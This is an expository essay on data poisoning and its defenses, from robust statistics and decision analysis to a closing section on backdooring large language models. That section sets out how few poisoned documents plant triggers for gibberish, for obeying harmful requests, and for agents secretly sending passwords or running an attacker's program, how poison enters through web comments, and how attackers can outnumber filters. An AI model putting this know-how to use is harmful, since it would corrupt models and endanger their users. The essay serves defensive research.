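The audit that Naveiro and colleagues suggest, in which a defender runs the attack on her own data, has a precedent in ordinary statistics. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) proposed a similar check, mainly out of concern that a few records might be responsible for a finding. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) defines the resulting metric as the smallest share of observations whose removal should, according to the method, change the outcome. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) extends the check to Bayesian analyses that rely on posterior samples.

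An audit would show the radon regulator, before she acts, that removing seven of 919 homes could reverse her decision. She could then find out who had access to the records, or measure more homes in Lake County. The audit would be useful even if the attacker had already deleted the seven homes, because the expected cost would be only 24 below the threshold and she would still see that her decision depends on a few records.

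An audit does not reveal whether anyone has tampered with the data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) notes that existing methods measure how much a result changes when data points are removed but give little guidance on how to interpret the change. It cites the finding that rugged terrain, which generally hinders economic development, does not do so in Africa. Two small island nations might account for that result even if nobody tampered with the data.

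Fragile conclusions are more common with large datasets because the posterior narrows as data accumulates. With 10,000 clean sensor readings, deleting the lowest 33 moves the center by 0.01, which is one posterior standard deviation. Deleting the lowest 1% moves it by 2.7 posterior standard deviations. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, least-squares regression is robust when the number of removed records is small compared with the sample, however many variables the model has. But a small change in an estimate can still reverse a conclusion if the estimate was close to zero or to a decision threshold.

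Audits can also miss a weakness. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose seven homes from 919, so the usual method estimates each record's influence once and adds up the largest values. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) investigates whether such shortcuts can overlook a subset of less than 1% of the data that would change the conclusion. On the soil data, Naveiro and colleagues found that an attack using essentially the same shortcut, ranking the sites once, never removed the flooding effect, even with 40 deletions. Their best methods, which updated their estimates as the posterior changed, nearly removed it with 20. A defender who relied on a single ranking would think her conclusion safer than it was.

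Better audits also help attackers. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), whose method can handle millions of observations, acknowledges this but recommends openness, because the weakness exists whether or not anyone measures it. That argument is persuasive when the attacker already knows the data and the model, since he can do the calculation himself.

### What a defender can check

Twenty readings at 2 look ordinary individually, but together they raise the variance of the 100 readings from 1 to 1.44. The variance of clean samples this size differs from 1 by only about 0.14 on average, so a defender who knows the clean spread should suspect tampering, although she would not know which readings to remove. The attacker can make this harder to detect by scattering his 20 readings around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The variance is then only 1.06, and the average still moves by 0.2.

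Checks on the remaining data are weakest against deletion, but provenance records can reveal it directly. These records list what was collected, when and from whom, and are kept where the attacker cannot alter them. If the radon survey's organizers had kept the number of homes measured in each county, the regulator could see that seven were missing. But the 919 homes already excluded incomplete cases, so an attacker could pass off deletions as further incomplete cases unless the records gave a reason for each removal. Provenance records also do not expose false readings from a genuine device that the attacker controls.

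Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the data's overall distribution and audits of the trained model. Their audits detected the attack only some of the time, and less often when the preference appeared only after a secret phrase.

*Trusted samples* are another option. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defenses that use a small clean set after training to detect poisoned models, identify poisoned inputs or correct the model's behavior. A small set is less useful for checking a statistical estimate. The attack on the soil data moved the estimated flooding effect by 0.37, and the clean posterior had a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the regulator resampled a quarter of the sites, her new estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, too large to distinguish the true value from the poisoned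 one reliably. She would need to resample about 66 of the 152 sites to separate the two values by two standard deviations.

Capping each record's influence can backfire. Regularization does this by penalizing large model coefficients, which reduces how far any one point can move the model. Koh and colleagues found that when the defender filtered points by their distance from the class center, stronger regularization generally increased the error. The restricted model could not fit both the poison and the clean data, and fitted the clean data worse.

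Partition-and-vote limits each record, including a deleted one, to changing one vote. To be certain of withstanding seven deletions, the radon regulator would need at least 15 models that all favored the work, because seven changed votes would leave eight against seven. Each model would have about 61 homes to cover 85 counties. Models with so little data would be unlikely to all agree on a decision this close.

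## What beliefs about the attacker gain, and what they cost when wrong

When the attacker set 20 of the 100 sensor readings to 2, even the best of the compared methods put the center 0.32 from the truth. A defender who knew what he had planted could have found the right answer with arithmetic. If 20% of the readings have an average of 2, the average of all the readings is

0.8μ + 0.2 × 2

Setting this equal to the observed average of 0.4 gives μ = 0.

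The error floor exists because an attacker who is free to choose Q can make two different centers produce the same mixture. If the defender knows Q and ε, each center produces a different mixture (the center is "identifiable"), so her error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

### Knowing what he planted

Suppose the attacker draws his readings from a normal distribution Q with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the same spread as the clean readings have around the true center. A defender who knows Q and knows that ε is 0.2 can use the mixture as her likelihood. With 10,000 readings, her posterior is centered near the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.013, which falls to 0.0013 with a million readings. A defender who assumes nothing about Q cannot guarantee an error below 0.32, however much data she has.

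The next table shows the results if she holds the same belief but the attacker does something else. The true center is 0, and each figure is the value a method converges to as the sample grows.

| What the attacker did | Plain average | Median | Posterior that assumes 20% poison around 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 20% around 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Planted 20% around −2 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.64 |

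If she is wrong about which side the poison is on, her estimate is worse than the plain average, because she discounts genuine high readings as poison and accepts the planted low ones as clean. With 10,000 readings, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.012, so the true value is more than 50 standard deviations from her estimate.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes the general pattern, in which the posterior under a wrong model concentrates on the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one in relative entropy. The posterior's width may also fail to match the chance error around that value. In the paper's example, an analyst assumes that readings have variance 1 when it is really σ². Her 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to each side of the average, although it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If each sensor reading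 has a 5% chance of being a planted 8, σ is about 2, and the interval contains 0.4, the wrong value on which the posterior concentrates, only about two times in three.

Treating ε as unknown solves the problem when nobody attacks, because the defender's model then matches the clean data exactly at ε = 0. But when the poison is around −2, her estimate settles near −0.5, still further from the truth than the plain average, and she concludes that only about 4% of the data is poisoned.

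A more flexible model of Q, which allows any number of poisoned clusters and infers how many there are, can mislead her in another way. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the clusters is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of clusters goes to zero as data accumulate. If the sensor's ordinary noise were slightly skewed, the model would keep adding clusters to account for the skew, and she could mistake them for the work of several attackers.

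### Knowing only how he can interfere

A defender who does not know what the attacker planted may still know what the attacker can access. For example, the attacker may be able to heat some temperature sensors but not edit the database. The heated sensors' readings then center on the wrong temperature, with the usual noise. Statisticians call this mean-shift contamination.

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) shows that this restriction on Q is enough to remove the error floor, even when the attacker controls nearly half of the sensors and can shift them by any amounts. The paper is about research that runs thousands of hypothesis tests at once, such as the search for genes linked to a disease, where the outliers are real effects rather than attacks.

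Their method uses the fact that the defender knows the shape of the noise. In outline:

1. Choose a frequency ω, place each reading x at the angle ωx on a circle of radius 1, and average the positions.
2. The noise shrinks this average by a factor of exp(−ω²/2). Divide by that factor to remove its effect.
3. What remains is the average position of the sensors' noiseless values. A share 1 − ε of them sit at the angle ωμ, and the heated sensors can move the average by at most ε in any direction.
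4. Test a candidate center by checking whether a share 1 − ε of the values could sit at its angle. Repeat for many frequencies.

If a candidate is wrong by v, its angle is wrong by ωv. Once ωv exceeds about 2ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.105 radians for ε = 0.05, no arrangement of heated sensors can hide the error. Higher frequencies therefore expose smaller errors, but the noise also shrinks the average more at those frequencies. To rule out a candidate that is wrong by 0.02, the defender needs ω to be above 5, where the noise shrinks the average to about a millionth of its noise-free size. With fewer than about a trillion readings, chance alone can produce an average that large.

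The floor therefore disappears very slowly. For a fixed ε below a quarter and a large sample, Kotekal and Gao prove that the best possible error is of order

ε / √log(eε²n)

With ε = 0.05, this is 0.024 for 10,000 readings, 0.017 for a million and 0.011 for a trillion, before a constant factor.

The gain depends on the shape of the noise. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of readings that different shapes require. To halve the error, a defender needs at most about twice as many readings if the noise is uniform over an interval, and about 16 times as many if it follows a Laplace distribution. If the noise is normal, she has to raise the number of readings to roughly its fourth power. For some unusual shapes, including one with density proportional to (sin πx / πx)², the average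 in step 1 is exactly zero at every high frequency, so the error stays at or above the order of ε however much data she has. When each reading consists of many measurements with normal noise, *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives a fast algorithm.

An attacker who can write to the database can give his readings any distribution, including the one that produces Huber's floor, so none of these results protects against him. However, a defender can find out who has access to her database by inspecting her own systems, whereas she has no comparable way to check her beliefs about an attacker's aims.

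### A choice among three defenses

The defender also needs beliefs about the attacker when she chooses a defense in advance. Suppose she can train on all her data without protection, filter it, or train only on a small set from a trusted source. The table gives invented figures for her loss in each case.

| Defense | No attack | Crude attack | Stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 15 |
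| Filter | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Trusted data only | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The filter stops most of the crude attack but does not help against the stealthy one, and discarding data adds a loss of 2. Training only on trusted data adds a loss of 5 because the set is small, but poison then has little effect.

Suppose past incidents lead the defender to assign probabilities of 0.90 to no attack, 0.07 to a crude attack and 0.03 to a stealthy one. Her expected loss is 2.55 with no defense, 2.49 with the filter and 5.10 with trusted data, so she chooses the filter.

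Those probabilities apply only if attackers behave the same way whatever defense she chooses. Suppose instead that an attacker appears with probability 0.10, sees her defense and picks the attack that hurts her most. He uses the crude attack if she has no defense and the stealthy one if she has a filter. Her expected losses become 3.0 with no defense, 3.4 with the filter and 5.1 with trusted data, so her best choice is no defense. Adversarial risk analysis accounts for this response by simulating the attacker's choice for each defense.

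The answer also depends on whether attackers can respond. If s is the probability that an attacker knows how to carry out the stealthy attack, and an attacker who doesn't uses the crude one, the filter's expected loss is 2.1 + 1.3s, which is less than 3.0 when s is below about 0.69. A defender who expects mostly unskilled attackers should therefore install the filter, even though the probability of an attack is the same.

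A worst-case defender ignores these probabilities and compares the largest loss in each row. Those losses are 30, 16 and 6, so she chooses trusted data.

If p is the probability that an attacker appears and responds in the most damaging way, the expected loss is 30p with no defense, 2 + 14p with the filter and 5 + p with trusted data. No defense is best when p is below 0.125, the filter is best between 0.125 and about 0.23, and trusted data is best above that.

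| Probability of an attacker | No defense | Filter | Trusted data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.05 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.50 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |

Here, underestimating p leads to a larger avoidable loss than overestimating it. If the defender thinks p is 0.05 when it is 0.50, she chooses no defense and loses 9.5 more than necessary. If she thinks it is 0.50 when it is 0.05, she chooses trusted data and loses 3.55 more than necessary.

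The defender can do better than any single row if she keeps her choice secret. Suppose she skips the filter with probability 0.46 and installs it otherwise, and the attacker knows these odds but not the outcome. The crude and stealthy attacks then each give her an average loss of about 15.5, so he gains nothing by knowing her odds. Her expected loss at p = 0.10 is about 2.5, compared with 3.0 for the best defense he can see.

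The worst-case rule also depends on a belief that the table lists every attack. If someone could corrupt the trusted source and cause her a loss of 40, trusted data would have the largest worst-case loss of the three options, and the rule would select the filter.

### Between expected loss and the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. The decision-maker finds the smallest achievable worst-case loss and decides how much more she could tolerate. Among the options whose worst-case loss stays within that limit, she picks the one with the lowest expected loss under her beliefs.

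In the example, trusted data has the smallest worst-case loss, 6. If the defender could survive a loss of up to 20, she could use the filter or trusted data, but she could not go without a defense, because she might lose 30. At p = 0.10 the filter has the lower expected loss of the two, 3.4. That is 0.4 more than with no defense, but the filter reduces her greatest possible loss from 30 to 16. If she could survive a loss of only 10, she would have to use trusted data, with an extra expected loss of 2.1.

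A cap on losses suits a defender who knows how large a loss would ruin her, which may be easier to estimate than the probability of an attack. The cap limits the damage from wrong beliefs but does not correct them, so she may still choose badly within it.

James Berger and Mark Berliner suggested in 1986 that an analyst who doubts her prior should work with a set of priors. Their set contains every distribution of the form

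(1 − h)π₀ + hq

where π₀ is her best guess, q is any distribution at all, and h is the share of her prior that she thinks could be wrong. This is Huber's contamination model applied to beliefs instead of data. A cautious defender can compute each defense's highest expected loss over the set, which is (1 − h) times its expected loss under π₀ plus h times its worst-case loss, and choose the defense for which this is lowest.

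Suppose π₀ is her original guess of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. She is an ordinary Bayesian at h = 0 and a worst-case defender at h = 1. With h = 0.1, the highest expected losses are about 5.3 with no defense, 3.8 with the filter and 5.2 with trusted data, so she chooses the filter by a wide margin. At h = 0, the filter beats no defense by only 0.06. Trusted data is the best choice when h is above about 0.21.

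Sets of priors can also show that the defender's beliefs do not determine which defense is best. If she believes only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.20, using no defense is best at one end of the range and using the filter is best at the other. She would then have to collect more information about attackers or use a cautious rule such as the cap.

### Does it matter whether he has seen the data?

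Some beliefs concern what the attacker knows. Researchers call an attacker oblivious if he picks Q without seeing the clean data, as Huber's does, and adaptive if he sees the data first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that if oblivious attackers were much weaker than adaptive ones, a defender could protect herself by keeping her training data secret.

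*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that adaptive and oblivious attackers are equivalent in special cases, including when they can only add points. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant extended this to every kind of corruption in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. They show that a defender can make a method that works against an oblivious attacker also work against an adaptive one by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it. The adaptive attacker can tailor his poison to the whole sample, but he does not know which points the defender will use, so the tailoring gives him little advantage. They conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data.

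Defending against an attacker who sees the sample can require much more data. For an attacker who can only delete points, Blanc and Valiant's bound on the sample size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. If the method originally needs 100 points, and the defender accepts a 10% difference in its behavior, the bound is about 500 billion points before a constant factor. The true requirement may be far smaller, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some increase is unavoidable. Their example is estimating how many different values a source produces, when it produces each equally often and there could be up to m of them. Against an oblivious attacker, who deletes data without seeing the sample, about √m observations are enough, because the defender can estimate the answer from the number of repeated values. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the defender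 then needs about m observations.

Canonne and colleagues report that oblivious and adaptive attackers are equally strong when the defender is estimating a center, as in the sensor example. Secrecy matters more if she only wants to test whether the center has moved from zero. Suppose each reading consists of a million independent measurements, 1% of the readings are poisoned, and she wants to detect a shift of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their formulas give 100,000 readings without poison, about 215,000 against an oblivious attacker, and a million against an adaptive one. But the test that needs only 215,000 takes impractically long to compute, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that, for fast tests, the oblivious attacker is as strong as the adaptive one.

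*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions that a defender can learn when an oblivious attacker adds points but not when an adaptive attacker does, however much data she has. The adaptive attacker adds points that make the sample look like one from a different distribution. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because the size of their larger sample depends on how many different values a data point can take, which is infinite in this family. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived.

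So in most estimation problems, a defender gains little from believing that the attacker has not seen her data. The gain in the loss table came from hiding her choice of defense, not her data.

### Training against simulated poisoners

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, designed a defense for neural networks against a near-worst-case attacker. It adapts adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, to handle poisoned training data.

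At every training step, the defender randomly splits a small batch of images into two groups, treating one as poison and the other as the attacker's targets. She then simulates an attacker who alters the poison images slightly so that training on them would push the model towards wrong answers on the targets. The model trains on both groups with their correct labels. The defender does not know the real attacker's target, so she uses new random targets at each step. She lets the simulated attacker use her model and training procedure, and limits only how far he can change each pixel.

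In tests on CIFAR-10, the attackers knew about the defense and, where possible, had trained their own copies of the defended model. Each result is an average over 20 trials. The defense reduced the success rate of an attack called gradient matching from 90% to zero. Simulating only gradient matching also protected the defender against other attacks. The success rate of MetaPoison fell from 70% to 10%, and that of an attack on models in which only the last layer is retrained fell from 100% to zero.

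When the defender simulated the last-layer attack itself, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%, and training took 40 minutes instead of 8. Ordinary adversarial training, designed for evasion attacks, reduced the attack's success rate to 5% but lowered accuracy to 78% or less. Two filters stopped the attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, but the researchers had given them the exact number of poisoned images. Both filters failed against backdoors that used a small patch as the trigger.

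The patch experiments come closest to comparing a guess about the attacker with preparation for the worst case. The attacker placed a patch of 4 by 4 pixels on 5% of the training images. In some runs it was a noisy checkerboard, and in others it was the logo of the Firefox web browser. The defender trained on images with simulated patches of her own, chosen in different ways:

| Patches in the defender's training | Success of checkerboard trigger | Success of logo trigger |
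|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| Random noise | 30% | 66% |
| Optimized to be as harmful as possible | 63% | 80% |
| Pieces of other training images | 26% | 26% |

A defender who expected noise did well against the noisy trigger but badly against the logo. Guessing more broadly that the patch would look like part of an ordinary image worked against both, and accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

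The optimized patch did worst, but this is weak evidence against worst-case defenses. Geiping and colleagues say the most harmful patch is hard to find by optimization, so the simulated attacker probably never found it. The successful guesses also came from choosing image patterns, not from reasoning about what an attacker wants.

Arce and colleagues argue for simulating a range of attackers. They show that ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case of their Bayesian method in which the defender puts all her probability on a single attack and settles on a single set of model parameters. They report that training against a distribution of attacks can protect against types of attack absent from training. These results concern evasion and may carry over to poisoning, but Arce and colleagues did not test this.

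### An experiment that would decide it

None of the studies discussed so far compares a defense derived from an attacker's aims with a worst-case defense on the same poisoned training data. The Enron emails that Koh and colleagues and Diakonikolas and colleagues used would be a reasonable place to start. An experiment could run as follows:

1. One team writes down its beliefs about the attacker's aims, budget and skill, simulates attackers from them, and builds a filter from the results. It fixes the filter before anyone designs an attack.
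2. The same team sets up worst-case defenses, such as SEVER and partition-and-vote. Every defense assumes the same upper limit on ε, and the team tunes them to have the same error on clean mail where it can.
3. A second team, with full knowledge of each defense, designs a separate attack on each one. Some of its attackers have aims that the first team considered likely, some have aims it considered unlikely, and some have aims it never listed.
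4. The teams measure the defender's loss from each attack, and from training without any attack, in units that reflect the harm of each mistake.

The second team must attack each defense separately, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not do when they tested BayesClean. Testing the unlisted aims is just as important, because it measures how much the defender loses when her beliefs are wrong.

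The results would give a table like the invented one above, but with measured losses, and the crossing points would show how probable an attack must be before each defense is worth using. The experiment would not measure how probable an attack actually is, or the share of real attackers whose aims the first team failed to list, so those figures would have to come from incident records.

The teams would also need many more than 20 trials per result. In the patch experiments, random noise and pieces of images differed by 4 percentage points against the checkerboard trigger, but the standard error of that difference was about 8 points. Detecting a 4-point difference at two standard errors would take about 300 trials of each.

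## A few hundred documents in a very large training set

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker between 1% and 45% of the training data. For a large language model, even 1% could mean millions of documents. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, however large the training set. If so, the fraction ε is the wrong measure of this kind of attack.

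### The near-constant number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. A standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random, and they trained every combination three times.

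Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to train a model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the data, the largest models would have required over 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

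The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. By their fitted curve, the attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that the curve depends on the range of data and the functions they allowed.

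The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it can vary with other training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with training steps one-sixteenth as large, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

Souly and colleagues studied a few simple behaviors and did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a small simulation, 100 examples of correct behavior cut the success rate of a GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%. Anthropic says in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training set, since someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

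### Tests with other models and harder behaviors

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacked models that learn to match images with captions. At a fixed poisoning rate, attack success rose quickly as the dataset grew and then levelled off, so it depended on dataset size as well as the share of poisoned data.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor made an AI agent, a model that can run commands, secretly send out the user's passwords once the system date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, nor did 750 examples making up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, installation was common. The runs covered only a narrow range of 795 to 3,181 clean examples.

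The proportion still mattered in one way, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor often fired without its trigger, which would make it easier to notice. Clean data can therefore help the attacker. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating a grading script, each with a prompt that encouraged the cheating. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same as before. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%. Their explanation is that a model trained only on poison can associate the behavior with the task, while clean examples of similar tasks leave the prompt as the only thing that predicts it.

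The strongest evidence against a universal figure of 250 documents comes from a more complex backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it survived all the later training. The researchers gave the largest model 32 attempts at each prompt. It ran the command at least once on 93% of prompts when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, but on only about 10% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The poison barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks.

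Hu and colleagues then tested the rare-string trigger at lower poisoning rates. In single training runs, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at a 0.1% poisoning rate, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for the gibberish attack. But those documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so they contained roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones. All the models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment cannot show whether installing this backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

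*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had already objected that making a model produce gibberish is a much simpler goal than making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the most advanced ones. The results for agents support that caution.

The poisoned share of the training data may matter more when the attack has no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They kept the poisoned share fixed while increasing both model size and training data, so larger models saw many more poisoned tokens. Before fine-tuning, the bias was roughly the same at every size. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, we would expect a stronger bias in larger models, unless the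 effect had already levelled off. One possible reason is that ordinary web pages also discuss Boeing and Airbus and compete with the poison, whereas no ordinary page contains a secret trigger.

The two studies also found different effects of later training. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning erased more of the bias in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models.

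### Why the average hides the backdoor

To see how a backdoor works in the sensor example, suppose every reading also carries a label, mode A or mode B, and the sensor has only ever run in mode A. The analyst models the readings as centered at μ in mode A and at μ + b in mode B. She doesn't expect the modes to differ much, so her prior for b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker plants k readings at 8, all labeled mode B.

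The clean readings show that μ is 0 but contain no information about b. With the normal likelihood, the posterior for b is therefore centered at

8k / (k + 1)

One planted reading moves it to 4, and 250 move it to 7.97. The number of clean readings does not appear in the formula, so even a billion of them would not change these values. The estimate for mode A remains correct, so a test on clean data would find no error.

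*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates how average performance changes when the training data come from (1 − ε)P + εQ, a mixture of clean data P and poison Q. If the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at the minimum, it rises only in proportion to ε². For the 13-billion-parameter models of Souly and colleagues, ε was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so ε² was about 3 × 10⁻¹².

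Poisoning damages real models more than this. Halder and colleagues trained language models with larger shares of poison and found that the damage grew as a fractional power of ε. They reproduced fractional powers in a simplified model with heavy-tailed data. Even if the damage grew as the square root of ε, one of the exponents their theory allows, the loss would rise by only about 0.13% times a constant factor.

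A trigger violates the condition that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. Changing b has no effect on the loss for mode A readings, so the clean loss is flat in that direction. A tiny amount of poison can therefore determine b.

Contamination theory does not rule out attacks this small. If two clean distributions differ only on inputs whose total probability is below ε, an attacker can make them indistinguishable, however much they differ on those inputs. A guarantee about average error therefore puts almost no limit on the error for triggered inputs, which ordinary users almost never produce but an attacker can supply at any time.

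### Counting documents

Partition-and-vote certificates measure robustness in documents, which suits this threat, but they can leave each model with little training data. If one document might change a model's vote, withstanding 250 insertions takes at least 501 models that would all agree without the attack. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

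The number of documents needed to backdoor a model is nearly constant across training-set sizes, which suggests a version of this defense that needs less compute. Suppose 100 documents could never backdoor a model, however small its training set. Then 250 documents could corrupt at most two of five models trained on separate parts of the data, and if all five would have agreed without the poisoning, the other three would still outvote them. No one has proved that such a threshold exists, and in fine-tuning as few as 20 poisoned examples were sometimes enough.

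A Bayesian defender should put her prior on the number of planted documents. If she instead gave ε a flat prior between 0 and 5%, she would expect 2.5 million poisoned documents among 100 million, and would see only a 1 in 5,000 chance that there were fewer than 1,000.

The defender's estimate of the attacker's costs also changes. In the earlier example, the simulated poisoner's gain V was uniform between 0 and 10, and an undefended attack succeeded with probability 0.9. Suppose each planted document costs him 0.01. If he needs 250 documents, he pays 2.5, and the attack is worthwhile with probability 0.72. If the defender thinks he needs 0.1% of 100 million documents, she would put his cost at 1,000 and conclude that nobody would try.

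Graf and colleagues provide some evidence for such estimates. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated planting comments. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. A randomly chosen page therefore had about a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into a training set, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones in. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comment sections, so an attacker who could find them in advance would need to try far fewer. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far less text than the documents of Souly and colleagues, and 250 of them might not install a backdoor.

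A likelihood that discounts poorly fitting points raises the number of planted points the attacker needs but doesn't make that number depend on the clean data. In the two-mode sensor example, a few planted readings at 8 have little effect under the density-power loss with γ = 0.5 and β = 1. With about 17 planted readings, most of the posterior moves to a value of b near 8, because that value fits all of them and no mode B readings contradict it.

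Discounting should work better against random tokens, which stay hard to predict however long the model trains. Hu and colleagues' poison is harder to discount because it reads like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix. Only the link between trigger and command is harmful, and the model may soon learn to predict it well, as happens with backdoored images.

The spectral filter would have trouble too. In the earlier example with 1,000 measurements per point, 250 planted points among 100 million would raise the variance in their direction from 1 to 1.0025, but chance alone would produce a direction with a higher variance, about 1.006.

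### When almost every flag is wrong

Suppose a defender has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Her filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, which would be excellent for most purposes. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. The probability that a flagged document is poison is

225 / (225 + 100,000) ≈ 0.2%

A flag is strong evidence of poisoning, since the filter is 900 times as likely to flag a poisoned document as a clean one. But only one document in 400,000 is poisoned, so only about one flagged document in 445 is poisoned.

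She can still remove everything the filter flags. By the rule for weighing the two mistakes, removal is worthwhile if keeping a poisoned document does at least 444 times as much harm as losing a clean one. Losing one ordinary web page out of 100 million does almost no harm, so this condition is easy to meet. Removal discards 0.1% of her data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to install the gibberish backdoor. The main drawback is that wrongly flagged documents may be concentrated in unusual material, such as rare languages, which the model would then learn less well.

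Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch nearly all the poison. If the attacker plants exactly 250 documents, a filter that catches 60% leaves 100. But an attacker who knows that the filter catches 90% can plant 2,500 documents so that about 250 get through. The filter will also probably catch far less than 90% of poison that reads like ordinary text.

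To find out whether anyone is attacking her, the defender has to find actual poison among the flagged documents. She can run slower, more resource-intensive checks on them alone. The next table assumes that each further check catches 90% of the remaining poison and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining clean documents, with errors independent of those in earlier checks.

| Stage | Poisoned documents | Clean documents | Probability of poison |
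|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 250 | 100 million | 0.00025% |
| After the filter | 225 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| After a second check | 203 | 1,000 | 17% |
| After a third check | 182 | 10 | 95% |

At two minutes per document, people would need about 3,300 hours to read everything the filter flags, but only 40 hours to read what remains after the second check. The 40-hour figure generously assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but a clean document flagged by the first may also be flagged by the second.

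Provenance can improve the odds before any filter runs. If the defender knew that poison could enter only through comment sections, and 3.4% of her documents had them, the same filter would wrongly flag only about 3,400 documents. The probability that a flagged document is poison would rise to about 6%. She could also close that route by deleting comment sections entirely. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Checking each source separately is not enough, because Clarke and colleagues showed that poison that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data.

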